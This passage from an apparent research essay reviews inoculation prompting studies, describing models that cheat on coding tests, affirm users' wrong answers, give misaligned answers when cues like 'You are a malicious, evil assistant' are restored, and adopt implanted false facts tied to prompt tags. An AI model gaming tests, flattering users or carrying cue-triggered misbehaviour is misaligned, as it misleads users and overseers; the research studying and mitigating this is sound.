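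Wichers and colleagues compared many instructions and found that those that produced the unwanted behaviour more strongly before training generally gave better protection. The correlation was 0.57 for both cheating on coding tests and agreeing with a user's wrong answers, 0.69 for abusive replies, and 0.90 for relying on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews. Unrelated instructions, such as "Answer in English", gave much less protection.

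But one of their results fits the prediction explanation less well. Before training, none of their instructions made the base version of Qwen 2 cheat on coding problems, presumably because it had not learned to follow instructions. The instructions still reduced cheating after training. The model may have learned early in training to connect the instruction with cheating, which would have left it less to learn afterwards.

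The role explanation implies that what a model learns under an instruction stays tied to that instruction, so restoring the instruction should bring the learned behavior back. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues tested this in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026), using models trained on bad medical, financial, legal, security and sports advice. The inoculated versions of Qwen2.5-7B gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time on average with no system prompt, and 48.1% of the time when the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" was restored.

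Some of that rise could come from the instruction itself, since it asks for malice. It is better evidence that the model has stored the behaviour when harmless prompts bring it back. Tan and colleagues found that even "You write secure code" could make an inoculated model misbehave. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used an invented word for a quarantined environment in its training prompts. In its main test, misaligned behaviour rose from 0.21 with the default prompt to 0.51 with a quarantine cue and 0.38 with a sandbox cue. The cues had no such effect without the fine-tuning, so they must have triggered something the model had learned.

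A cue's wording only partly predicts whether it will bring the behaviour back. Kwon and colleagues compared the model's internal activations under each test prompt with its activations under the training prompt. For misalignment in the 7-billion-parameter model, activation similarity had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the rate of misbehaviour, compared with 0.67 for text similarity. In a separate experiment on capital letters, text similarity did not help predict the behaviour. A model may therefore return to the internal state in which it learned even if later prompts omit the instruction used in training. However, the evidence is correlational and covers only two behaviours.

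An instruction can also restrict learning without predicting anything. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, report that a fixed, arbitrary prompt in the training examples can stop a trait from appearing when that prompt is absent. They extended seven earlier set-ups and found that this effect can explain part of the apparent benefit of inoculation. When they reworded the instruction many times, both the wanted and unwanted traits came back more fully.

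By contrast, *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* found that training instructions asking for the behaviour kept some of their protective effect even when the same instruction was in the test prompt. If the models had simply learned to show the behaviour only when given the instruction, it should have returned in full. These instructions also worked better than placebos. In three models of 6.9 billion parameters, a strong instruction cut emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.2–0.3%.

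Both explanations therefore seem partly right. When an instruction makes the text easier to predict, the model has less to learn from the text, and some of what it does learn depends on the instruction being present. The two effects can easily occur together, because training computes the remaining gradient with the instruction in the context.

It remains unclear how much each explanation accounts for the effect of Slocum and colleagues' instruction to pretend. Restoring the instruction and asking about the claim would be a poor test, because even a model without the fine-tuning gives the false answers when told to pretend. A better test would use details that appear in the training chats but not in the instruction, such as the name of a bakery. If the model recalls the bakery only with the instruction restored, the role explanation is right about that detail. If it also recalls the bakery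 without the instruction, the instruction blocked only what could be predicted from it.

A model that does not assert a false claim may still not know the truth. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* examined models that affirm users' wrong answers to arithmetic problems. On a test designed to rule out shortcuts, inoculation rarely led the models to correct the user. Any test of a label should therefore count "that's false" separately from "I don't know".

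### Belief that depends on a tag

A label can control belief much more closely than Slocum and colleagues' warnings did. The single model in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* learned to accept most unfamiliar false facts that were labelled by a tag around them in its system prompt.

The training text may explain why a tag controlled belief so much better than a warning. Each document followed a masked tag stating that document's fact, so the tag predicted what the document would say across thousands of subjects. The researchers also added documents about true facts so that the model wouldn't learn to treat the tag as a sign of falsehood. Other examples had no tag, an empty tag or a fact unrelated to the question, and they trained the model on the original model's ordinary answers. A model that accepted the false claims everywhere would have predicted those answers poorly.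 Slocum and colleagues' training text had no comparable examples that raised the claim's subject without a warning and gave a true answer.

In Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiments, tags marking text as reliable or unreliable affected learning only after the model had seen which tag went with which kind of text. A disclaimer might likewise work much better in a corpus that contained many disclaimed claims and stated the true versions elsewhere. This is an inference, since the experiments used tags rather than disclaimers.

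The model's internal activations also depended on the tag. When false statements were inside the tag, words such as "false" almost never appeared in the Jacobian lens. They appeared more often when the same statements were elsewhere in the system prompt, though still less often than in the original model.

Belief that relied on the tag was less secure than belief from SDF when a user challenged it. Models trained by SDF on a single fact also held to that fact more often, in every class, on questions that assumed the true account. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward the tagged model for following a fact without mentioning its source. This made the model more persistent when challenged, but still less so than with SDF, and it did slightly worse on the questions that assumed the true account.

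The tagged model also differed from SDF models on events after its training data ended, for which it tended to cite the prompt as its source. A model that can identify a claim's source may treat the claim as information it was given, even when its other answers agree with the claim.

### Speeches written on assignment

An assignment to argue one side resembles an instruction to pretend, because both determine what the writer says regardless of what the writer believes. Suppose a debating competition assigns a speaker to defend free buses in Velmar, and a developer later trains a model on her speech. The developer can include the assignment in the training example or leave it out.

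If the developer removes the assignment from a debate speech, the model should learn from the speech as it would from a sincere one with the same wording. Kutasov and colleagues deliberately deleted their extra instructions, and the model still learned the behaviour that those instructions had produced. Removing a debater's assignment could likewise teach a model the speaker's side, even if nobody intends it.

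If the assignment stays in the training text, it makes some parts of the speech much easier to predict than others. The table illustrates this with made-up probabilities for two words, each at its first appearance in the speech.

| Word in the speech | Probability without the assignment | Probability with it | Gradient without it | Gradient with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "cuts" in "scrapping bus fares cuts car traffic" | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
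| "half" in "the central car parks stood half empty" | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

A model can predict the speech's conclusion from the assignment, but not the speaker's invented facts about the car parks. If the prediction explanation is right, a visible assignment should therefore weaken implantation of the conclusion and leave implantation of those facts almost unaffected. This is an inference from the formula and from experiments on other kinds of text, which did not include debate speeches.

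Emergent misalignment is a fairly close parallel. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" blocked most of the broad misbehaviour, but the models still learned the narrow behaviour in the examples, such as writing insecure code, and showed it without the instruction. The researchers suggest this may be because the instruction was aimed at the broad behaviour. An assignment to defend free buses is similarly aimed at the conclusion, so a model may still learn the particulars.

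Mallen, a co-author of Wichers and colleagues' paper, notes that the paper's best results in supervised fine-tuning came from instructions that described the misbehaviour quite specifically. For coding, one such instruction asked for a solution that passes the given test and fails on other inputs. Slocum and colleagues' instruction to pretend was also specific, since it contained the whole false account. An assignment that listed the facts to use might protect a model better than one that only named a side.

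The wording of the assignment could matter too. In an experiment on agreement with users, Wichers and colleagues found that "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct". Instructions to say that the user was correct also did poorly. An assignment to argue that free buses cut traffic is an instruction to say something, so it may also work less well. But the researchers don't explain the difference, and it may not apply to debates.

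Under the role explanation, by contrast, the model learns the entire speech as something a debater says, so neither the invented facts nor the conclusion should affect its ordinary answers. Riché and Warncke's arbitrary prompts make this plausible, especially if every assignment has the same wording and so works like a tag. But the model might then repeat the speech's claims when a question is phrased like a debating motion.

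A visible assignment may protect a model better in a corpus that covers both sides. If one speaker is assigned to defend free buses and another to oppose them, a model that always predicted "cuts" would do badly on the opposing speeches. Its loss would be lower if it used the assignment to predict the word. Warnings on documents that all support the same claim create no such pressure. The assignment would protect the model less against the invented facts, because the opposing speaker may never mention Velmar's car parks.

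A model could therefore finish training on two-sided debates with no firm view about free buses but a false belief about how full Velmar's car parks were. If it then wrote out its reasoning on bus fares, it could cite the car parks as evidence and reach the conclusion about free buses that the assigned roles had kept it from learning directly.

Studies that train models to persuade do not necessarily measure whether the models' own views change. Wichers and colleagues trained Qwen 2 on about 24,000 persuasive but abusive replies from Change My View, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. Adding instructions that asked for abuse during training made the trained model's replies less abusive and slightly raised their persuasiveness scores. The researchers did not measure whether the model came to agree with the replies it had trained on. Taubenfeld and colleagues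 did find that a model's ratings shifted after it trained on answers it had written while playing a Republican, but those were answers to political questions, not debate speeches.

An experimenter could measure the effect on a debater's views by training one model on the Velmar speeches with their assignments and another on the same speeches without them. The loss for both models should cover only the speeches, since a model that also learns to write assignments has trained on different text. The experimenter would then ask both models about free buses and the car parks, first in ordinary conversation and again with the assignment restored.

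If the prediction explanation is right, the model that saw the assignments should believe the conclusion less than the other model does in ordinary conversation, but believe the facts about the car parks just as much. If the role explanation is right, it should believe both less, and both beliefs should return when it is given the assignment. The experimenter would also need to give the assignment to a model that wasn't trained on the speeches, because any competent chat model will defend free buses when told to. The facts about the car parks appear only in the speeches, so if the trained model mentions them, it must have learned them there.
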